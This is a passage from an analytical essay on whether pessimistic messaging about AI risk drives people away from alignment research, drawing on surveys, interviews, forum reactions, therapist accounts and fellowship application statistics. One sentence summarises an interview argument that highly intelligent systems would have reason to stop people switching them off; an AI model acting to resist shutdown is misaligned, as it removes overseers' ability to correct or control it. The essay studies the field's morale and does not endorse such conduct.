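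The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and interpretability, which examines how models work internally. Berg and colleagues suspect that these areas are popular because they offer direct, measurable progress in the short term. They see this as a possible misallocation of effort, but regular results may also help people keep going.

Respondents also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. We would expect them to be fairly calm if fear drove people out, because the most anxious should leave first. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety. The field may attract more anxious people than it keeps, but it clearly keeps some. A general tendency to worry, rather than AI, would also explain some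 of the distress in Greenberg's survey.

The sample is biased because AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment. Researchers who had stopped reading the forum because they found it too bleak would not have seen the invitation.

Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. A newcomer who judges opinion in the field by what people say in public may therefore come away with a more alarming view than researchers hold.

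These answers predate the worry that AI will soon do much of the research itself, and more recent evidence on morale comes from individual accounts. *Have we already lost?* (2026) asks whether disaster has already become likely and beyond the AI safety community's control. It answers no, but says that the question has become hard to avoid and describes a growing pessimism since 2024, shared by others in the same circles. The researchers who told Transformer that they had become less worried moved in the opposite direction. Without a new survey, it is impossible to say which change is more common.

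### Machine-learning researchers outside the field

People already working on alignment have, by definition, not been deterred from entering the field. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all from outside alignment. Gates chose 92 of them from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students, so many could have moved into alignment without much retraining.

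Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have reason to prevent people from switching them off. Participants said whether they found each argument valid, and some also said whether they would work on alignment. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them to ask whether the interview had any lasting effect, and 82 replied.

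Gates, in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, reports that 42 of the 82 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve (15 per cent) said it led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and interest in AI was growing anyway, so some might have changed their views without the interview. Still, few interviewees can have been avoiding the subject so strongly that they wouldn't answer an email about it.

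The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people had said during the interview that they had changed their minds. The correlation was 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. Gates did not correct for the many other correlations in the analysis, but chance would produce one this strong only about four times in 10,000. But people who like to please an interviewer might have said yes both times, and Gates tended not to ask the first question of people who seemed unmoved or frustrated.

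Neither participants' views on when advanced AI would arrive nor their opinion of the two arguments predicted whether the interview had a lasting effect. Their stated interest in alignment predicted action even less well, since none of the 12 people who did something new at work had said they would be interested in alignment research. This is a reason for caution about experiments that only ask people what they intend to do.

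The interviews also suggest why researchers don't work on alignment. About 55 people discussed whether they would. Three already did, and 13 were interested with reservations. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested usually said that they had other priorities or skills, that they wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or that they weren't at the forefront of such research and so wouldn't be a good fit.

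The last of these reasons is low self-efficacy, and the need for a research question also concerns what a person could usefully do. But the belief that nobody can solve alignment is not among the main reasons. Many participants instead expected ordinary AI development to take care of it, or assumed that companies, governments or somebody else were handling it, so they saw no need to provide a solution themselves.

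This evidence suggests that doubts about whether alignment is solvable did little to keep researchers away. The evidence is limited, because Gates did not ask systematically about solvability or fear, and a frightened person might also tell herself that "someone will fix it". The answers were also sorted into categories rather haphazardly, according to the published analysis itself. It would be worth asking similar researchers directly how likely they think the problem is to be solved and how much difference they think they could make.

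Participants who expected advanced AI sooner were, on the whole, more interested in working on alignment. This runs against Witte's model, which predicts that a nearer threat will put off people who see no remedy. Participants who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were also slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. They should have been less sympathetic if repeated warnings usually made people defensive. Both patterns could arise because interested people read more, and neither rules out avoidance in a minority.

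### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI was adopting a strategy of helping humanity to "die with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard to. At the end he suggested that the post might be an April Fools' joke, but many readers took it as his real opinion. The post is the nearest thing to a natural test of the prediction, because a founder of the field told hundreds of its members that the threat was overwhelming and the remedy would almost certainly fail.

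Yudkowsky recognised that this could destroy motivation, because extra work hardly seems worthwhile if doubling the chance of survival still leaves it at about zero. He therefore proposed measuring success in "dignity", which people would earn by improving humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds would earn one unit, so raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would count as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent.

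This measure uses the same log-odds as the earlier calculation of a newcomer's effect, but doesn't convert them into a change in the probability of survival. Leaving out that step protects morale, because a pessimist who can't expect to save the world can still expect to earn some dignity. In Witte's terms, Yudkowsky kept the threat at its maximum and restored response efficacy by changing what the response was supposed to achieve. However, the measure doesn't help anyone choose between alignment and an unrelated cause.

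He also warned against the common habit of escaping despair by assuming whatever would have to be true for one's favourite plan to work. He argued that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption and soon lose touch with reality. Yet he offered readers another escape in the joke at the end, where he said that those who preferred to believe there was plenty of time were welcome to, and that he expected them to be happier and more productive.

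Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50 per cent likely, had burned himself out to some degree and was now trying a little less hard. His reason fits the calculation, since effort changes the probability most when the odds are about even. He also sounded tired, and an outsider can't tell how much the reasoning and the tiredness each contributed to his partial withdrawal.

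The post drew more than 500 comments, many of them from readers describing its effect on them:

- One reader said it had literally brought them to tears. The same reader thought that some guidance on coping would be nice, partly because it might make AI researchers more productive, but doubted that it was worth a large effort.
- Another rejected the whole framing as emotionally equivalent to giving up, and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for survival.
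- A third felt that they were going crazy when they saw how popular the post was, and did not expect it to make anyone happier or more productive.
- A fourth said that the post, along with a technical report whose strategy they found unworkable, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.
- Several others said that it had made them more determined, including one who resolved to stop leaving the problem to the experts.

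The readers in the last two cases had assumed that competent people had things under control. Learning otherwise lowered their opinion of the field but made them think it needed them more. This seems odd under Witte's model, since they had just lost confidence in every existing remedy. Gates's participants who believed that others were dealing with the problem might have reacted in the same way. A bleak message can therefore recruit people who stayed out because they were confident in others' work, while discouraging people who already had doubts.

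The newly convinced reader's response was still danger control, but it fell well short of a career in alignment. When asked about their plans, the reader said they would spend four days thinking about alignment to see whether they could make any progress. They lived in Europe, didn't know of any suitable organisations there and expected the work to remain a hobby.

Some readers reacted with recklessness rather than avoidance. They asked whether the community should now consider desperate plans it had ruled out as too risky or unethical, and one remarked that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky and others objected that such plans would harm people without saving anybody. Neither Witte's model nor learned-helplessness theory predicts this reaction. A few people doing something dangerous might be a more worrying effect of hopeless messages than many people losing interest.

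A climate activist said in the discussion that despair had become one of the main threats to their movement, because some members grew so depressed they could no longer act. The movement had responded by training people to choose work they could sustain for a decade. In the activist's experience, optimism was neither necessary for action nor helpful. This is one person's account of another cause, but it includes both the predicted paralysis and a way out of it that doesn't depend on better odds of success.

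### What a psychotherapist sees

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has described six kinds of client, with identifying details changed. One of them, an anxious newcomer, resembles the person in the prediction. She believes that AI is extremely dangerous, that nobody knows how to align it and that there is nothing she can do. Her previous therapist treated the fear as irrational, which made her more anxious. The account doesn't mention the predicted avoidance, such as no longer reading about AI or concluding that the danger was exaggerated.

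Greenberg makes a similar point about therapy. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for a feared outcome, and many clients feel better afterwards. Someone who has spent months studying the case for AI risk has already weighed the evidence and still thinks the danger is real.

Another client worked at a start-up trying to slow ageing. He came to believe that AI would either kill everyone or solve ageing by itself, so he decided his job was pointless and quit. He even wondered whether to bother flossing. His loss of efficacy spread to everything except AI. In the attributional version of learned helplessness, helplessness spreads this way when people attribute their failures to a global cause, but he reached his conclusion by argument, not through repeated failure. Someone in his position might be easier to recruit into alignment, because his other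 plans have lost their appeal.

Two more clients were too engaged. An interpretability researcher followed the subject so constantly that it had become his identity, and he felt lonely because his family didn't share his concern. An undergraduate did nothing but work on AI safety until he burned out, then became depressed because he could no longer work on it. Both would have reported trouble switching off. The undergraduate might later have seemed to have lost interest, although he stopped because he was exhausted.

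The fifth client was a recent graduate who found people in the field so impressive that he could hardly bring himself to apply. When he did, every organisation rejected him, and he took an ordinary job because he had bills to pay. Social cognitive career theory explains most of this story without mentioning extinction, because he had little confidence, met a barrier and chose something else. The sixth was an academic computer scientist who found the arguments convincing but began to doubt them, without new evidence, because eminent colleagues thought that people who worried about AI were odd. The psychotherapist attributes her doubt to social pressure, though it might look like denial.

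None of the six is a clear case of someone who became frightened, stopped believing the remedy would work and then avoided the subject. This is weak evidence about how often that happens, because people who avoid thinking about AI are unlikely to choose a psychotherapist who specialises in it, and any who do choose one may not recognise their avoidance.

### People who don't answer

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who stayed engaged with AI risk, so it suffers from survivorship bias. People who found the subject unbearable and stopped thinking about it don't answer surveys for alignment researchers, comment on bleak forum posts, or write about why they left.

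A simple example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that 100 people start working on AI risk, and that a survey some years later finds that 29 per cent of those who remain feel hopeless. At least two histories would produce that figure:

| | Hopelessness has no effect on leaving | Hopelessness drives people out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hopeless to begin with | 29 | 50 |
| Hopeless people who leave | 0 | 30 |
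| Other people who leave | 0 | 1 |
| People who remain | 100 | 69 |
| Hopeless people who remain | 29 | 20 |
| Share of those remaining who are hopeless | 29% | 29% |

The prediction is false in the first history. In the second, 30 of the 31 people who left felt hopeless. A survey of the people who stayed can't show which one happened, even if they all answer honestly.

The bias can also make the field look unhappier than it is, because people with psychological difficulties are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. Greenberg's survey may therefore overstate distress among people who work on these problems while missing those whom distress has driven away.

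Gates's interviews avoid part of the problem, because most of the sample came from conference submissions and 95 per cent of the people who received the follow-up email replied. Someone who became less interested in AI risk after the interview could therefore still be counted. Even so, everyone in the sample had agreed to spend up to an hour discussing the future of AI with a stranger, and people who were already avoiding the subject might have refused.

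To study people who disengage, researchers would have to identify them beforehand. They could ask everyone who enquires about an introductory course how dangerous they think AI is, how frightened they feel and what they think they could contribute, then contact all of them a year later, including those who never started the course. Researchers should pay people to complete the second questionnaire and make it about computing careers in general, because those who disengaged would be especially likely to leave an email with "AI risk" in the subject line unopened.

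## What training programmes record about entry, rejection and retention

Training programmes record what people do as well as what they say. If bleak messages had driven away large numbers of prospective researchers, applications should have fallen after 2022, the year of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, or at least grown more slowly than interest in AI.

### Applications since 2022

The fullest record comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications from summer 2024 onwards. The table also includes the 461 applicants in *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, the 429 that MATS reported for the following winter, and the number of people who took courses at BlueDot Impact.

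| Year | MATS, summer programme | MATS, following winter | BlueDot participants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | no count | no count | 400 |
| 2023 | 461 | 429 | 900 |
| 2024 | 1,184 | 878 | 3,500 |
| 2025 | 1,454 | 1,296 | no annual figure |
| 2026 | 2,210 | no count | over 10,000 in all years |

Applications to the summer programme almost quintupled in three years, growing by about 69 per cent a year. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave nearly the same rate for MATS in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) and relayed a report that BlueDot's applications were growing 4.7-fold a year. The winter programmes drew fewer people than the preceding summer programmes, perhaps because students are freer in summer, so it is best to compare programmes in the same season.

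MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, but the 1,633 first-timers alone outnumbered everyone who applied in summer 2025, so repeat applications don't explain the rise. MATS has also added tracks in policy and other subjects, which attract people who would never have done technical research. Yet its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,683 of the summer 2026 applicants chose the track for experimental research on AI.

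People with doctoral-level education, who usually have other good options, also kept applying. Their share of applicants rose from 20 per cent (about 240 people) in summer 2024 to 28 per cent (about 360) in winter 2026. The summer 2026 figure is only 8 per cent, but it is probably unreliable because the education categories for that summer add up to 75 per cent.

Applications have also grown at least as fast as machine learning as a whole. By one rough estimate, the number of machine-learning papers doubles every two years, or grows by 41 per cent a year.

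The number of jobs has grown much more slowly. In early 2024 MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of 489 full-time staff in non-technical work at 45 organisations. The total including technical staff was about 1,100, which leaves roughly 600 technical posts. The number of technical posts had been growing by about 21 per cent a year. Such counts miss people at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations.

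### Other reasons for the growth

Applications might have grown even faster if the public message had been more hopeful. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made millions of people think about AI for the first time, so the pool of possible applicants also grew. Nobody has measured this pool, but suppose that 10,000 people with suitable skills took AI risk seriously in 2023 and 100,000 did in 2026. The share who applied to the summer programme would then have fallen from 4.6 to 2.2 per cent, even though the number of applications almost quintupled.

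MATS also widened its advertising in 2023, with a Twitter post and mentions on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. MATS had not yet seen a large influx from these when it described the campaign.

BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, the year it began running courses every month, so its enrolment figures partly reflect how many places it could offer. Funding explains less of the growth at MATS, where the stipend hardly changed while applications multiplied. It was $4,800 a month in winter 2023–24 and, according to MATS, $5,000 for autumn 2026. Pay after the fellowship may matter more, because MATS is a recognised route into leading AI companies, which offer some of the highest salaries in the world.

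MATS also shortened its form for summer 2026, so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. Applications rose by 52 per cent that summer, compared with 23 per cent the summer before.

Some of the new applicants may not be worried about AI. A critic has claimed that half of MATS's fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. A defender of the programme disagreed, but accepted that fellows now spend far more time on machine-learning experiments than on reading about strategy. Someone who applies because the research is interesting and the prospects are good has no fear to control, so her application is not evidence against the prediction.

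The growth rules out a collapse in recruitment, but a sizeable minority of the people who hear the warnings could still be responding with avoidance.

### Who stays

In 2025 MATS reported that 80 per cent of those who had graduated before that year were working in AI safety or security. Its latest figure, for everyone who graduated before 2026, is 75 per cent. The two figures cover different groups, and recent graduates have had less time to find work, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving the field.

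An earlier survey shows how much a retention figure can depend on who answers. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 78 per cent were still working on alignment, with 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent doing independent research. The response rate implies that about 85 alumni didn't reply, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of them still worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

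The true figure was probably somewhat below 78 per cent, because people whose careers are going well are more likely to answer a survey about careers. MATS gives the same warning about its 2025 survey of 123 alumni. At the time of the earlier survey, MATS was also looking up where each of its alumni worked, usually from public information. This avoids non-response, but knowing where somebody works doesn't explain why they changed jobs.

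Even a perfect count of alumni would describe an unusual group. They had chosen to apply to MATS, which told applicants that it was looking for people motivated to reduce catastrophic risk and rejected most of those who applied. High retention among the people it accepted shows that committed people with mentors and funding usually carry on. A frightened programmer without a mentor or funding might behave quite differently.

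Retention figures also can't distinguish people who avoid alignment from people who just work in another field. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had an academic post in another subject but still thought about alignment in their spare time. A count of jobs would class this person as lost to the field, although they weren't avoiding it.

Course completion has the same weakness. BlueDot's published history gives the number of people trained but not a completion rate. MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows to take an online alignment course before they began their research. About a quarter attended none of the four discussion sessions, and only about 15 per cent attended all four. MATS thought this was probably because mentors had set their own reading and some had told fellows to give the course low priority. Without that explanation, an observer might have concluded that most of the fellows were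 losing interest.

### More applicants than places

A shortage of places would explain why capable people leave, even if fear played no part. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 15 per cent in both summer 2023 and winter 2023–24. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, it took 98 fellows that summer, or 6.7 per cent of completed applications. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent. The figure of 4.3 per cent also given for summer 2025 includes people who started an application but didn't complete every stage.

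Programmes with low acceptance rates may be turning away suitable applicants as well as unsuitable ones. In summer 2026, MATS passed 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants through a first screen and sent 804 on to mentors. The mentors ranked 189 as people they would like to work with, but a third of those (63) went on a waiting list instead of getting an offer. When the acceptance rate was about 15 per cent, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better.

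MATS limits its places because it lacks money and mentors' time. For winter 2023–24 it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and used the savings to admit about 18 more people. Almost all the mentors it surveyed said supervising one more person would slow their own projects.

Fellows still compete for jobs after their fellowships. If applications grow by 69 per cent a year and technical posts by 21 per cent, the ratio of applications to posts rises 2.7-fold in three years. Growth of 21 per cent on 600 posts adds about 126 a year, while organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. The real gap is smaller, because some people do several fellowships and others find work at organisations that the count omits.

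The best-known evidence of unemployment comes from a MATS follow-up of 18 of the 36 participants in a four-month programme extension that ended in July 2024. Five months later, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and three (17 per cent) had no paid position. Because the sample is so small, the confidence interval for that 17 per cent runs from about 6 to 39 per cent. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of this plan succeeding. It attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety posts and partly to gaps in skills and a lack of backup plans.

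Sixteen people also answered a survey near the end of the extension. At least 60 per cent worried about their technical readiness, and at least 60 per cent worried about the shortage of jobs and the fierce competition for them. No more than 30 per cent raised concerns about whether alignment can be solved at all. In the models' terms, doubts about self-efficacy and the job market were more common than doubts about response efficacy. However, the people with the strongest doubts about alignment may not have applied for the extension.

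Mentors' opinions also suggest that ability was not the only obstacle. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, they rated their enthusiasm for fellows continuing in research at an average of 8.1 out of 10, but thought only 23 of 56 could get a job on an AI company's safety team within a year. By the end of the programme, fellows most often saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career, followed by funding. Of the 42 who applied for a grant to continue, 12 were unsuccessful.

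MATS still describes AI risk as a "talent-constrained" problem. This can be true even when there is a surplus of newcomers, because employers mostly want people who need little supervision. But a newcomer who reads that the field is short of talent and then receives five rejections may well conclude that she lacks talent. Under Witte's model, this loss of self-efficacy could push her into fear control if she also finds AI frightening.

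### Repeated rejection and helplessness

Repeated rejection resembles the helplessness experiments more closely than reading a frightening essay does, especially because applicants may put considerable effort into each attempt. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports 31 hours spent on a single application, though this was an unusual case with nine interviews in one week. In winter 2023–24, one mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem.

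By the experimenters' measure, applicants have more control than the dogs whose panels did nothing. Applying to MATS in summer 2026 raised the average applicant's chance of a place from zero to 5.7 per cent. Ten independent attempts with the same odds would give an applicant a 44 per cent chance of at least one offer. Real attempts aren't independent, however, because the same weakness often leads to repeated rejections.

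Applicants may find it hard to see what their effort achieves. MATS (2026) compared the information in people's applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. MATS could study only people it had admitted, whose scores were all fairly high, and this makes any relationship look weaker. Still, a rejection is a poor guide to how well someone would have done. MATS has said it would rather turn down a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

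*My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who had failed to get into two other fellowships. Eight of the nine MATS research groups they applied to rejected them, but the ninth accepted them. They attributed part of the outcome to luck. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it regularly accepts candidates after many attempts.

In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers. This could mean that people improve between attempts, or that weaker applicants don't reapply. Among those whose applications reached mentors in the experimental track, the relative gap was smaller, at 25.9 against 14.6 per cent.

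Many rejected applicants also don't try again straight away. Even if all 567 returning applicants had come from the winter 2026 round, which had 1,296 applicants and about 120 places, roughly half of the people rejected in that round didn't apply for the following summer. Some will have found a job or another fellowship, and others may have judged their chances poor. Helplessness could account for some of the rest, but MATS doesn't record when returning applicants last applied, how far they got, or what happened to those who didn't reapply.

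To test whether rejection causes helplessness, a programme could fill its last few places by lottery among applicants whom mentors consider equally good. It would then offer everyone in the lottery something well within their reach, such as a guaranteed place on a short course or a small paid project. If rejection does cause helplessness, the losers should decline the offer more often than the winners, and those with several earlier rejections should decline most often.

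Losers might also decline because they think they aren't good enough, so the programme could tell half of them that mentors had wanted them and only chance had kept them out. If they then accepted the offer, a mistaken belief about their ability would have been holding them back. If they still declined, helplessness would be more plausible, since the helpless dogs often failed to learn even from a successful jump.

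No training programme appears to have published a comparison like this. The only evidence is a few personal accounts. One MATS alumnus had been applying for safety jobs "for years now", had found short-term grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that they could make a difference. That doubt looks like the start of helplessness, but it is also a sensible conclusion after years of rejections. Jay Bailey, a trainee whom MATS didn't select for the in-person part of its winter 2022–23 programme, said that the process had clarified how best to contribute to alignment. MATS published that comment as a testimonial, so it was unlikely to choose a negative one.

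### People who never apply

Programme records begin when someone opens an application form. They omit people who read about AI risk, despair and never return to the subject, as well as people who never hear of MATS or prefer their current jobs.

MATS has noticed the same problem with its stipend. Many alumni said they would have taken part for less money, but MATS pointed out that people for whom the stipend was too low wouldn't have become alumni. It did hear of one person who would have applied if the pay had been better. Another person, who had no technical background, found few mentors open to people who simply wanted to think about intelligence, and felt unsure about applying. Neither mentioned fear of AI, but two cases are too few to show how common any reason is.

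People who abandon an application are easier to study. The two acceptance rates for summer 2025 imply that about 2,280 people started an application and about 1,450 completed every stage. MATS may have rejected some of the other 800 or so between stages, but it presumably has contact details for the rest. It could ask them why they stopped, how dangerous they think AI is and whether they still read about it. They were interested enough to start, so their answers would reveal more about disengagement than another survey of alumni.
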